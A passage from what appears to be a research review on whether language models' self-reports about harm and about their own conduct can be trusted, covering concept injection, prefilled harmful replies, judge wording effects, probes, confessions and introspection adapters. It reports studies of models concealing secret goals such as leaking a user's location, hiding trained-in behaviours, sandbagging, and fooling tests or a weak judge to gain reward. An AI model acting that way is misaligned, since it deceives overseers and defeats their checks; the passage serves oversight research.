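Removing Gemma's refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Macar and colleagues suggest that refusal training teaches models to deny having thoughts. The model may have had the same information all along but needed stronger evidence before it would say yes, and the figures fit this explanation. The rates after removal give a sensitivity (d′) of z(0.638) − z(0.073), or 1.81. At the same d′, a hit rate of 10.8% implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, which is too low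 to show up in most experiments.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found something similar in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model denied having received an injection, but the researchers found clear signs that it had detected one when they translated activations at intermediate layers into word predictions. These signs weakened in the last layers. Adding to the prompt a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

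*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that a model's answers can completely fail to reflect such a change. Ferrara altered the internal computations of eight open models while they worked on ordinary test questions, then asked them whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of trials with and without an alteration, the answers distinguished the two with an AUROC of about 0.5007, which is chance level. Yet linear probes detected the alteration with 75.0% and 95.8% accuracy in the two models for which Ferrara had calibrated its strength. A model fine-tuned for the task detected it almost perfectly, so the test could register success.

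One of the eight models, Qwen2.5-7B, always gave the same answer but was less confident after an alteration. Its confidence distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.647. This resembles the hypothetical model in the discussion of meta-d′, which had poor verdicts but better-informed ratings. The lower confidence may come from general disruption rather than recognition of the change, because Ferrara fully matched the control disturbances for disruption in only one model. Even so, researchers who test harm judgments should record the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and the model's confidence along with its answer.

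### Detecting something without identifying it

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the concept injection experiment with 821 concepts in two open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection in a few dozen trials without one. But Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9% of replies, and Llama in at most 12.9%.

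The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. Three-quarters of Qwen's were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its reply, while its correct ones came later, after an average of 43 words at the layer with the longest delay. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen detected the injection about as often but mentioned the right concept much less often at the later layers.

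Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened without identifying what it is. The models often name the right concept only because the continuing injection makes them talk about it. Macar and colleagues also found that detection and identification depend on largely separate mechanisms.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer some evidence that the content of an internal state affects the model's report. They injected concepts into only the earlier parts of the conversation, then asked the model to choose among nine. With the helpful document in the prompt, its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible 3.17. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the lingering effects of an injection can make a word more likely without the model recognising it as injected.

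Even the evidence for detection is weaker than the low false-alarm rates suggest. At many layers, Qwen said yes as often when Lederman and Mahowald asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when they asked about Qwen itself. At one of the better settings, Qwen said in 29% of replies that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. A general tendency to say yes probably explains some of the effect, but not all of it, because Qwen reported injections more often than it made either of these claims.

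### Introspection or a general sense that something is odd

*Can LLMs Introspect?* argues that a model might pass Lindsey's test by noticing anything odd, whether in its activations or in the text. To test this, the researchers added trials with normal activations in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. When the models could report only an injected thought or no disturbance, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma 3 27B often reported an injected thought in these trials. This is weak evidence, since the models could not report that the oddity was in the text.

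The researchers then added that option. Llama's answers were near chance and favoured injection, while Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. Neither model could reliably distinguish a strange prompt from a change to its activations, although the researchers accept that training could probably teach them to.

Their other objection would apply even to a model that passed. They think introspection in the strong sense requires a second process that monitors the first, ideally with its own circuits and its own kinds of failure, such as misplaced confidence in a right answer. They argue that behaviour alone can't show that such a process exists, because every answer a model gives depends on its activations in some way.

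*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed with these objections in mind. Every prompt listed ten labelled tokens. The researchers injected a concept at one of them, or at none, and the model had to identify which token, if any. The prompt text was the same each time, and only the first token of the answer counted, so the model could not infer the answer from words it had already written.

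| Model | Named the right position | Correctly answered "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. Accuracy fell below chance with random disturbances of the same size, so the models weren't just responding to the size of the change. The percentages are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials.

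Zou and colleagues also found that a group of 32 attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens, influenced whether a model reported an injection. One or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it named. When the researchers made those later heads attend to a different position, the models tended to name that position instead.

A general sense that the text is odd can't explain these results, because the text never changed. But Zou and colleagues didn't test whether the models could distinguish an injection from a strange prompt, so they haven't answered that objection. The rest of the disagreement is about definitions. Zou and colleagues count noticing an anomaly in one's own activations as a form of introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria, while *Can LLMs Introspect?* requires a separate monitoring process.

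Whether a separate process does the monitoring matters less for harm than it might seem, because someone who asks a model about a request wants the answer to depend on how the model represents that request. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes a criterion closer to that need, that a model's decision and its report about the decision share computational structure. For harm, researchers could look for components that affect both a refusal and the stated reason for it.

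### Disowning harmful replies

Lindsey also tested whether models can distinguish their own words from words inserted into their replies. A developer can write the start of a chat model's reply and have the model continue from there. Lindsey asked Claude to read a sentence and name the word that came to mind, but inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When asked whether it had meant to say that word, Claude usually called it an accident. When Lindsey injected the bread vector into the activations from before the answer, Opus 4.1 more often said it had meant to say the word. Injecting the vector after the answer had no such effect. The model's statement about its intention therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, as the grounding criterion requires.

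Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, asked the same question about harmful replies. They tested ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 1,085 harmful requests. They inserted the opening of a compliant reply, let the model continue, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. On requests where the insertion had changed whether the model refused, the models said they had intended the resulting reply 25.3% of the time on average.

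An average claim rate is hard to interpret alone, because a model that disowned everything would score zero. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also asked the models about their ordinary replies to the same requests. Qwen3-14B showed the largest difference, claiming 86.8% of its ordinary replies and 12.7% of those with an inserted opening (a d′ of about 2.3). The models with 3 or 4 billion parameters showed little difference or claimed the replies with inserted openings more often.

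The ordinary replies were generally refusals and the altered ones were harmful, so a model could do well on this test by disowning anything harmful, without any information about the insertion. Nguyen and colleagues checked this by inserting harmless text unrelated to the request. The Qwen models then claimed the altered replies about as often as their ordinary ones. Their answers to "did you mean that?" seem to have depended on whether the text was harmful. A model can determine that by rereading the text, so these answers would fail the internality criterion. The two Gemma models in this test still disowned the altered replies more often than their ordinary ones, so their answers must have depended on something other than harm.

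The answers also depended on the question. When Nguyen and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B whether anyone had tampered with the reply, it nearly always answered no, whether or not someone had. But it usually answered that it had not meant to write those replies. Perhaps the model treats the question about intention as a chance to distance itself from harmful text, and the question about tampering as an accusation to deny. Nguyen and colleagues can't tell whether the difference comes from the design of the questions or from safety training.

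The reasons models gave for disowning a reply mostly concerned safety or intent. Llama models cited their policies in 51% of cases, Gemma models cited a failure of their safety protocols in 53%, and Qwen models said in 54% that they had not intended the reply, without giving a more specific reason. To test whether refusal was involved, the researchers removed the refusal direction from six models. In all six, the difference between claim rates on ordinary and altered replies shrank to within 6 percentage points of zero.

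Removing a random direction often reduced the difference too, and in Qwen3-14B it did so about as much as removing the refusal direction. The evidence that refusal plays a special role is clearest in Gemma 3 27B, where the difference was about 18 points after removing random directions and 2 after removing the refusal direction. Macar and colleagues found that removing a refusal direction from the same model made it far better at reporting injected concepts. The ability to report one internal state can therefore depend on a mechanism that hinders reports of another. A developer who tested a model on injected concepts would learn little about whether it recognises its own harmful replies.

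Nguyen and colleagues also trained nine models to answer the question about intention correctly. The training improved the answers of every model with at least 8 billion parameters, but it did not improve their answers to the question about tampering. It also made most of the models more likely to continue an inserted harmful opening, by up to 29 percentage points, even though it had rewarded only their answers about themselves. They recommend using an independent safety filter rather than self-reports.

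### What carries over to harm judgments

The 20% success rate for injected concepts is a poor guide to how often a model will describe a harmful request correctly. The reasoning models described earlier called at least 95% of harmful requests unsafe. Information about harm is normally in the text, so the model doesn't have to detect a hidden change. For the same reason, detecting a disturbance without identifying it is a smaller problem here.

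The limits on what an injection can prove do apply here. The reply-inversion test is evidence of grounding, but it relies on artificially shifting the model's internal state. Tang and colleagues' results show that a report's response to an artificial value and its accuracy on natural values need separate tests.

A researcher could test whether a model's verdict depends on its internal harmfulness signal by using pairs of requests that differ by a word or two, such as questions about killing a process and killing a person. The researcher would keep the text of the harmless request but set its score along the harmfulness direction to the value that the harmful request produces naturally. If the model then called the harmless request harmful, its verdict would depend on that signal at a strength that occurs in normal use. If it didn't, the verdict might depend on some other representation of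 harm, even if a probe along that direction agreed with every verdict when the activations were left unaltered.

The test would need to include changes of the same size along random directions, to rule out general disruption. It would also need unrelated questions whose answer is no, to rule out a tendency to say yes. Finally, it would have to cover several layers, because changing only one might leave copies of the information elsewhere.

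Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" suggests a way to improve on the study of harmful replies for questions about intent. A researcher could insert a harmful opening into the model's reply, then alter the activations from before the reply to resemble those of a model about to comply. The model would then be more likely to say it intended the reply if its answer depends on those earlier activations, but would still deny intending it if its answer depends only on the harmful text.

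## How the question changes the answer and the state

The introspection experiments mostly changed a model's activations while keeping the question fixed. Changing the question while keeping the request fixed can also change the verdict. A new wording may shift the model's criterion, which is how much evidence it needs before it calls a request harmful, or change how much information about harm the answer carries. It may also alter the activations that the answer is supposed to describe.

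Accuracy alone can't distinguish a shifted criterion from lost information. In the earlier invented example, lowering the criterion from 0 to −0.5 cut the model's accuracy from 80% to 77% but left its d′ at 1.68. A wording that left the criterion at 0 but reduced d′ to 1.48 would also cut accuracy to 77%, because the model would call 77% of harmful requests and 23% of harmless ones harmful.

| What the question changes | d′ | Criterion | meta-d′ |
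|---|---|---|---|
| Only the criterion | Same | Moves | About the same, if the confidence thresholds move too |
| The information behind both verdict and rating | Changes | May stay the same | Usually changes with d′ |
| Only the information behind the confidence rating | Same | Same | Changes |
| The activations | May change | May change | May change |

Researchers need probe scores from before and after the question to detect a change in the activations, because such a change leaves no distinctive pattern in the answers. If the question adds the same amount to every score, the probe's d′ stays the same but its old cut-off no longer works. If the question scrambles the ranking of the requests, d′ falls.

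The position of the question also matters. The activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so a question that follows a request can change the activations at later tokens, where the model produces its answer, but not those at the request itself. A question that precedes the request can change both.

### Rewording a question about harm

The most direct evidence on harm comes from language models that judge other models' replies. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 prompts for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. The prompts differed in whether the judge had to assess a reply claim by claim or as a whole, and in whether it was given an expert persona. Zhang wrote three wordings of each combination. The judge used every prompt to assess six models' replies to 400 harmful requests.

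The judge called 13.3% of DeepSeek V3's replies harmful with one prompt and 37.5% with another. Rewording alone could account for most of that difference. The judge called 13.3% of replies harmful when the prompt described it as an expert in AI safety assessment, and 33.3% when the prompt described it as a seasoned content safety specialist and differed slightly in other phrases.

Copyright accounts for most of the variation across prompts. The share of copyright replies that the judge called harmful varied by 39.6 percentage points, compared with 5.4 for misinformation, 4.3 for chemical and biological topics, and zero for harassment. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the test, so they contributed nearly 10 of the roughly 12 points by which the six-model average rate varied. The judge's verdicts on dangerous content varied much less than that average.

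Zhang thinks the wordings induced different levels of strictness. Such a shift in the criterion fits the rewordings fairly well, but it can't be the whole explanation. If only the criterion had moved, a prompt that flagged more replies overall would have flagged everything the other prompt flagged, and no model's rate could have fallen. But switching from claim-by-claim to overall assessment in one pair of prompts raised DeepSeek's rate from 21.1% to 31.8% and lowered MiniMax M2's from 4.2% to 0.5%. Zhang had no human labels, so nobody can calculate d′ for these prompts or tell which was most accurate.

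A high correlation between scores under two wordings doesn't rule out a shift in the criterion. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between a judge's harm scores for replies before and after its instructions were paraphrased. If the paraphrase had added 0.2 to every score, the correlation would have been perfect, but more replies would have crossed the cut-off.

### Superficial features of the text

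Adding a feature unrelated to safety to the text can also change the verdict, even when the question stays the same. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) showed 11 judges a reply and a copy of it that opened with an added apology for being unable to answer. The judges were allowed to call the two equally safe. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy by 97 percentage points (wins minus losses), Command R preferred the original by 49 points, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

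Comparing near-identical texts exaggerates the problem, because even a tiny preference can decide the result. When the judges compared replies from two different models, adding apologies to one model's replies changed its win rate by at most 15 points. Swapping the order of the replies changed it by up to 29 points.

Ordinary tests can hide this weakness. Models often apologise when they refuse, so a judge that relies on apologies will usually agree with human raters. In signal detection terms, its d′ will be high until harmful replies contain apologies too. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges that agreed more with people were not necessarily more robust. Combining several judges reduced the effect but did not remove it.

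The judges in this study date from 2023 and 2024, so it doesn't cover current models. Specialised safety judges have similar problems, though. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested four of them on replies rewritten in different styles and found that small changes in style could raise the share of harmful replies a judge missed by as much as 24 percentage points.

A verdict that never changes isn't necessarily better. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges new information or a different definition of safety. The judges could learn from new information, but they rarely changed their verdicts when the context or definition differed from what they already treated as safe. A judge can therefore ignore a relevant instruction even if an irrelevant apology affects its verdict.

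### "Yes", "no" and the order of the options

A model that approves of an action should answer "yes" when asked whether it approves and "no" when asked whether it opposes the action. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested this on 20 moral dilemmas with ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, in 23 configurations and about 1.35 million trials.

For each dilemma, let p₊ be the chance that the model endorses a course of action when "yes" expresses the endorsement, and p₋ the chance when "no" does. Huang calculates

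stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

bias = p₊ − p₋

The same calculation works for harm. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Is this harmful?" 90% of the time and "no" to "Is this harmless?" 40% of the time. Its stance is 0.3, a mild lean towards harmful, and its bias towards "yes" is 0.5. Someone who asked only the first question would think the model was nearly certain.

Huang also varied which option the prompt listed first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of −0.91 when "yes" came first, so it answered "no" to both questions on nearly every dilemma. Huang attributes −0.70 of this to the answer word and −0.21 to the position, which implies a bias of about −0.49 when "no" came first. Some of this model's answers were unusable, so the exact values are less certain than the direction of the bias.

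In other models, a yes/no test missed the problem. GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning turned off had a bias of only −0.08 on that test. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B and balanced their order and meaning, the model showed a pull of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. A pull towards the word "no" may have cancelled this effect in the yes/no version. Reasoning changed these effects but didn't reliably remove them, though Claude Opus 5 at its maximum setting showed only small ones.

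*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found a bias towards answering "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. In English, changing a neutral A/B question to a yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%.

This complicates the results of *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026). In one of its 218 dilemmas, a friend is ready to put down an injured deer. One version asks whether to tell the friend to go ahead, and the other asks whether to stop the friend. Answering "no" to both means choosing inaction whatever the outcome. Gemma 3 12B did this in 55% of dilemmas. Gemini 2.0 Flash did it in 6% and answered "yes" to both in 23%. Lee and colleagues call the double "no" omission bias, but "no" always meant inaction in their test, so a preference for the word "no" would produce the same answers.

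One prompt designed to reduce the bias asked models to state a moral principle before answering. It reduced double "no" answers on average but increased double "yes" answers. Another asked models to argue against their initial answer, which made double "no" answers more common.

### Borderline cases

Lee and colleagues chose dilemmas on which a model gave conflicting answers when prompted to follow five different moral theories. Double "no" answers averaged about 30% on these dilemmas and 12% on a sample of those they left out, so wording seems to matter most when the decision is close.

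Huang's model of the answers explains why. If θ is the model's stance on a dilemma, its chance of endorsing the action is

p = σ((θ ± m)/s)

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a probability. The framing shifts the stance by m in one direction or the other, much as a change of criterion would, and s measures how gradually the answer changes around the balance point. Take m = 0.3 and s = 0.1. For a firm stance of 0.8, the two framings give probabilities of over 0.99, so the framing appears harmless. For a weak stance of 0.1, they give 0.98 and 0.12.

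The same pattern may explain why wording affected verdicts on copyright much more than verdicts on harassment. A developer who tested a question's wording only on blatantly harmful requests could easily conclude that wording doesn't matter.

### Asking what could happen or what did happen

Similarly worded questions can require different information. In *The Self-Report Inversion* (2026), two Claude models estimated quantities such as the population of Senegal after reading a misleading figure. When asked what *could* bias the estimate, the models named the figure almost every time, whether or not it had affected them. When asked what had *actually* changed the estimate, they named it in 41.7% of trials where the estimate had moved towards the figure and 4.5% of the others.

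The last two numbers, treated as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, give a d′ of about 1.5. The "could" wording gave almost no information about influence, because nearly every answer was the same. The models weren't necessarily wrong, since a misleading figure could bias an estimate even if it didn't in that case. The evidence for the better wording is limited, because only 24 estimates moved, and in many of those the model may have just repeated the figure.

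Questions about harm have the same ambiguity. In the reply-inversion test, the model is asked whether a prompt "could" cause harm, and it could reasonably answer yes about a request for help sharpening a knife. Asking whether a direct answer would probably help someone cause harm is closer to what a safety team wants to know.

### What a rating question does to the state

Martorell and Bianchi measured models' states before and after asking the models about those states. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played the user in 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models, which had 1 to 27 billion parameters. After every reply, they asked the model to rate its wellbeing, interest, focus or impulsivity from 0 to 9. They removed each question and rating before the conversation continued, so earlier ratings could not affect later ones.

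They built a probe for each state from replies written under opposite instructions, such as to be happy or to be sad. They applied each probe to the model's last reply before the question, and again at the token where the answer began. The probes passed two checks. Steering along them changed the tone of replies as intended, and instructing models to express a state generally changed that state's probe score.

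Before the question, ratings had a significant positive association with the matching probe in 13 of the 32 combinations of model and state. In those combinations, the probe explained 2.0% of the variance in the ratings. After the question, 19 combinations had such an association, and in those the probe explained 13.6%. Selecting significant results inflates both percentages, but across all 32 combinations the probe still explained more after the question (8.4%) than before it (1.0%). Over the course of a conversation, the ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus rose on average while their probe scores fell.

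The rating question moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about reply length moved it just as far. The rating question also changed how the scores ranked. Scores at the start of consecutive replies had a median correlation of 0.50, which fell to 0.12 when one of the scores came after the rating question. Recalibrating the probe's cut-off could correct for a uniform shift, but not for a change in ranking.

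Every question required a single-digit answer, so preparing to write a number may account for much of the change. Martorell and Bianchi also acknowledge that the later probe score may partly reflect the rating the model is about to give, because both come from the same activations.

Steering along the probed directions can change the ratings. Pushing the activations along a state's direction changed that state's rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations. Ratings differed by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points between negative and positive pushes, depending on the state. But in the two smallest Llama models, the state's own direction had a larger effect than all 20 random directions in only four of eight tests. In one of these models, steering only during the conversation before the question barely changed the ratings for three of the four states. Most of the effect came from steering during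 the question and answer.

The ratings were also rarely specific to the state the model was asked about. A rating was more closely associated with its own probe than with the other three in only nine of 32 combinations, and chance would produce about eight. In Llama 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating followed the interest probe far more closely than the wellbeing probe. Larger models did no better on this measure or at reporting the state that preceded the question.

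Martorell and Bianchi did not test questions about harm. Questions about a request may be less vulnerable to the effect they found, because the request remains in the conversation and the model can still use it when answering. The results are more worrying for questions about the model itself, such as whether it intended to cause harm. Asking about the past may not help much. When they asked models how they had felt while writing the last reply, the ratings matched the earlier probe scores only slightly better.

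### Probes depend on wording too

The wording of a text can affect a probe's result as well as the model's stated verdict. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) tested this with a method called PA-CCS, which builds on Contrast-Consistent Search, a way to train a probe without labels. The researcher adds "Yes" to one copy of each statement and "No" to another, then trains the probe to score one copy near 0 and the other near 1. These scores are meant to show whether the model treats the statement as true.

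PA-CCS applies the probe to pairs of safe and harmful statements. Some pairs differ only by the word "not". Others use different wording, such as a statement that women are effective leaders and one that they are too emotional to lead. Each pair gives four scores. Suppose they are 0.92 for the safe statement with "Yes", 0.08 for it with "No", and 0.11 and 0.89 for the harmful one. The contradiction index multiplies the scores with the same ending and adds the results:

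0.92 × 0.11 + 0.08 × 0.89 = 0.17

A low index means the probe accepts one statement and rejects the other. A probe that always gave 0.5 would have an index of 0.5. A second measure, polar consistency, compares how strongly the probe accepts the safe statement with how strongly it rejects the harmful one. It is close to zero when the scores match, and negative when the preferred statement changes with the ending.

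Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models. In those with at least 2 billion parameters, 28% of layers separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy, compared with 1.6% in smaller models. Even in the larger models' layers that reached this accuracy, the median contradiction index was 0.41, not far below the 0.5 of an uninformative probe.

In the larger models, both measures were similar for negated and reworded pairs, but changed a lot when the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". The word "not" appeared in about half the safe statements and half the harmful ones, so its presence alone could not reveal the answer. These results are fairly good evidence that the probes responded to the meaning of the negation. But the comparison covers only layers that already separated safe from harmful statements reasonably well, and averages can hide pairs on which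 a probe's classifications contradict each other.

PA-CCS also differs from the probes in earlier sections because it measures whether a model represents a harmful statement as true, while they measure whether it represents a request as harmful. Its basic check would still be useful for those probes. A probe that flags a request for instructions on disabling a smoke alarm should give a different score to a request for instructions on how to avoid disabling one. If it gives both the same score, it may be relying on vocabulary, as word-frequency classifiers do.

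### What to vary and what to report

A researcher who wants a verdict that doesn't depend on one wording can ask about each request in 12 forms. Four have "yes" and "no" as the options, and they vary whether the question asks if the request is harmful or harmless and which option comes first. The other eight use A and B, and also vary which letter stands for which answer. With three paraphrases of each form, each request would need 36 short questions, each in a new conversation. For 1,000 requests that is 36,000 questions, which is practical because Huang ran far more trials.

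Every version of the question should use the same definition of harm. A separate set of questions should change the definition or add relevant context, to check that the verdict changes when it should. The requests being judged should include borderline ones, reported separately, because blatant cases can make any wording look reliable.

The earlier advice to record the probabilities of "yes" and "no" also applies to numerical ratings. In Martorell and Bianchi's study, a rating averaged over the probabilities of all ten digits correlated at 0.44 with the wellbeing probe after the question, compared with 0.35 for the most probable digit. Free-text answers are a useful check because they avoid fixed options. Huang had models state their decisions in their own words and had two other models classify them. The classifiers agreed 99.3% of the time when both gave a classification, and the decisions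 had a median correlation of 0.87 with the models' numerical ratings of the same dilemmas.

The question about harm should come after the request, so that the probe's score at the last token of the request is the same for every wording of the question. A second score, taken at the start of the answer, shows how much the score has changed by then. The researcher should repeat this second measurement with an unrelated question that has the same answer format, because otherwise an effect of the format could be mistaken for an effect of asking about harm.

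The results should include d′, the criterion and meta-d′ for each wording, with their uncertainty, and the share of requests whose verdict changed between wordings. Averaging across wordings would hide differences that affect the comparison with the probe. In the invented example, the probe had a d′ of 2.95, and one wording lowered the verdicts' d′ from 1.68 to 1.48. That wording would also lower the stated-to-probe ratio from 0.57 to 0.50, even though the model and the requests were the same.

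## What follows for oversight that relies on asking the model

People who oversee a language model can ask it about harm for several purposes, and each needs a different match between the model's words and something else:

| Use | Typical question | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Screening requests | Could this request cause harm? | The verdict and the request's actual harmfulness |
| Sending uncertain cases to people | How sure are you? | The confidence rating and whether the verdict is right |
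| Asking about past conduct | Did you break any instructions in your last answer? | The report and what the model did, and sometimes why |
| Auditing fine-tuning | Has training given you any harmful habits? | The description and the behaviour the model has learned |

Screening requires accurate verdicts but not introspection. When a probe of the model's internal representations disagrees with its verdict, the disagreement matters mainly because it suggests that the model could do better. Sending uncertain cases to people also requires a good type-2 AUROC, which measures how well the model's confidence separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Sonnet 4.5 had a good type-2 AUROC for its refusal predictions, but GPT-5.2 did not.

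A model asked about its past conduct can often reread the conversation, but the text may not reveal whether it meant to do harm. Auditing is the most demanding use of asking the model, because a habit learned in fine-tuning may exist only in the weights. Models with inverted personas failed to describe what they had learned.

### When harmful requests are rare

In an invented example, one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the model labels 80% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones as harmful (d′ = 2.49). Out of a million requests, it flags 800 harmful ones and 49,950 harmless ones, so only 1.6% of the flagged requests are harmful. In a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, that figure would be 94%. A model could therefore do very well on a benchmark and still overwhelm human reviewers with false alarms.

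Raising the criterion would reduce false alarms, but the model would also miss more harmful requests. If d′ stayed the same and the model flagged only 0.1% of harmless requests, 21% of its flags would be correct, but it would catch only 27% of harmful requests. To catch 80% of them and have half its flags correct, it would need a d′ of about 4.0.

In the comments on *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), one of its researchers points out that a provider with a fixed budget for investigating flags needs to know a lie detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate, and that a single summary score can hide both. A screen with many false alarms can still be useful if its flags go to a second automatic check instead of to people. In the example, the screen would reduce a million requests to about 51,000.

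### Training a model to admit its mistakes

Overseers can also try to train models to give better answers about themselves. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, developed a method called self-report fine-tuning. They wrote 385 school-level factual questions and turned each into two short conversations, one with a correct answer and one with a wrong answer. They then trained GPT-4.1 on all 770 conversations to give those answers and then say truthfully whether each had been true. None of the conversations mentioned hidden aims.

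The researchers then gave the model four long tasks in which the system prompt contained a goal and an instruction to keep it secret. In one, the model had to organise a day trip while sending the user's location to an outside email address. When they asked afterwards about hidden goals, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having any. The fine-tuned model's answers identified hidden goals with an F1 score of 0.98, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of the cases where it had none. Under further questioning, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

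Questions about harm worked worst. The model was less likely to choose the statement "I am engaging in behavior that could cause harm" than to admit to hidden goals. Some of those goals, such as booking overpriced flights, weren't obviously harmful, which explains part of the difference. Li, Phuong and Tan also suspect that earlier training made the model reluctant to call itself harmful. If so, an overseer may learn more by asking about secret goals or broken rules than about harm.

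The model could read the hidden aim in the system prompt when it answered, so the results are weak evidence that it can access its internal states. In another test, the fine-tuned model answered questions about transcripts from the original GPT-4.1. It detected hidden aims nearly as well but revealed fewer details.

The fine-tuned model may also have made some of its confessions because it was less likely to obey the system prompt. When a user's instruction conflicted with the system prompt, the original model followed the system prompt 72% of the time and the fine-tuned model 61%. Li, Phuong and Tan doubt that this was the main cause of the confessions, but they recommend tests in which an honest answer breaks no instruction. They also acknowledge that the method may not work for aims that a model acquires in training.

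### Introspection adapters

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to get models to describe behaviour they had learned in training. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each to show a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or adding errors when asked to correct spelling. They then trained one adapter, a small set of extra weights attachable to any copy, to make each copy describe its own behaviour. In a second stage, using copies held back from the first, they trained the adapter to make accurate descriptions more likely than inaccurate ones.

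The main test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and were further trained not to disclose them. An investigating agent identified the behaviour in 59% of attempts with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best tool that reads activations. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the models.

The adapter also helped with nine models that behaved normally in plain text but complied with harmful requests written in a cipher. Summaries of its reports identified the failure to refuse in seven of the nine models at least once in five attempts, but the reports never mentioned the cipher.

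These results suggest that models contain information about their behaviour that they don't normally report. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, even a minimal adapter at a single layer achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance. Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter draws out an ability the model already has, but they don't claim it produces introspection in the strict sense.

The adapter's main weakness is that it produces false reports. When the researchers attached it to the original Llama model, it often attributed behaviours from the adapter's training examples to that model. The AuditBench score doesn't penalise this much, because the agent makes ten guesses and succeeds if any one is right.

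The problem is clearer in a test on models trained to underperform deliberately, which is called sandbagging. With the adapter, two such models claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of replies, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models without that behaviour, a d′ of only 0.56. The reports were also wrong about the details, usually describing the kind of sandbagging in the adapter's training set.

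The choice of training examples can affect how readily an adapter reports harm. Adding models with harmless roles to the training set lowered the average rate of correct reports by misaligned AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%. An adapter can also report behaviours without reporting the aim behind them. One model had learned 52 behaviours that all served a hidden aim of getting high scores from the model that graded its replies. With the adapter, it reported 16 of the behaviours but never the aim.

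Building an adapter is expensive, because it requires hundreds of fine-tuned models, but applying it to another model with the same base is cheap.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for getting a model to report on its own past conduct. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking gives its answer, a system message prompts it for a confession. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only on honesty and completeness, and admitting to misconduct never reduces the reward for the main answer.

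In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI defines this as a share of all cases, so the share of misconduct that went unconfessed must be higher. If the model had broken its instructions in half the cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of its misconduct. Most failures to confess occurred when the model didn't realise it had done anything wrong.

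Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model might not learn to deceive the judge of its confessions. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so it gets more reward on average by cheating. If the confession judge would believe a false denial half the time but accept an honest admission more often than that, the model gets more reward on average by admitting the cheating than by denying it. An admission is usually easy to support, since the model can point to the place where it cheated.

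OpenAI tested confessions with a weak judge that couldn't count words reliably. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate as training continued and eventually disclosed nearly every failure.

The argument depends on how easily the judge can check an honest report, so it is weaker for internal judgments. A judge can count the words in a sentence, but it can't tell from the transcript whether the model regarded a request as harmful.

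With a newer version of the training, confessions also sometimes disclosed the model's conduct but not its motive. They improved on most tests but appeared to get worse on sandbagging. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to keep its score below a threshold.

### Whether training teaches only plausible confessions

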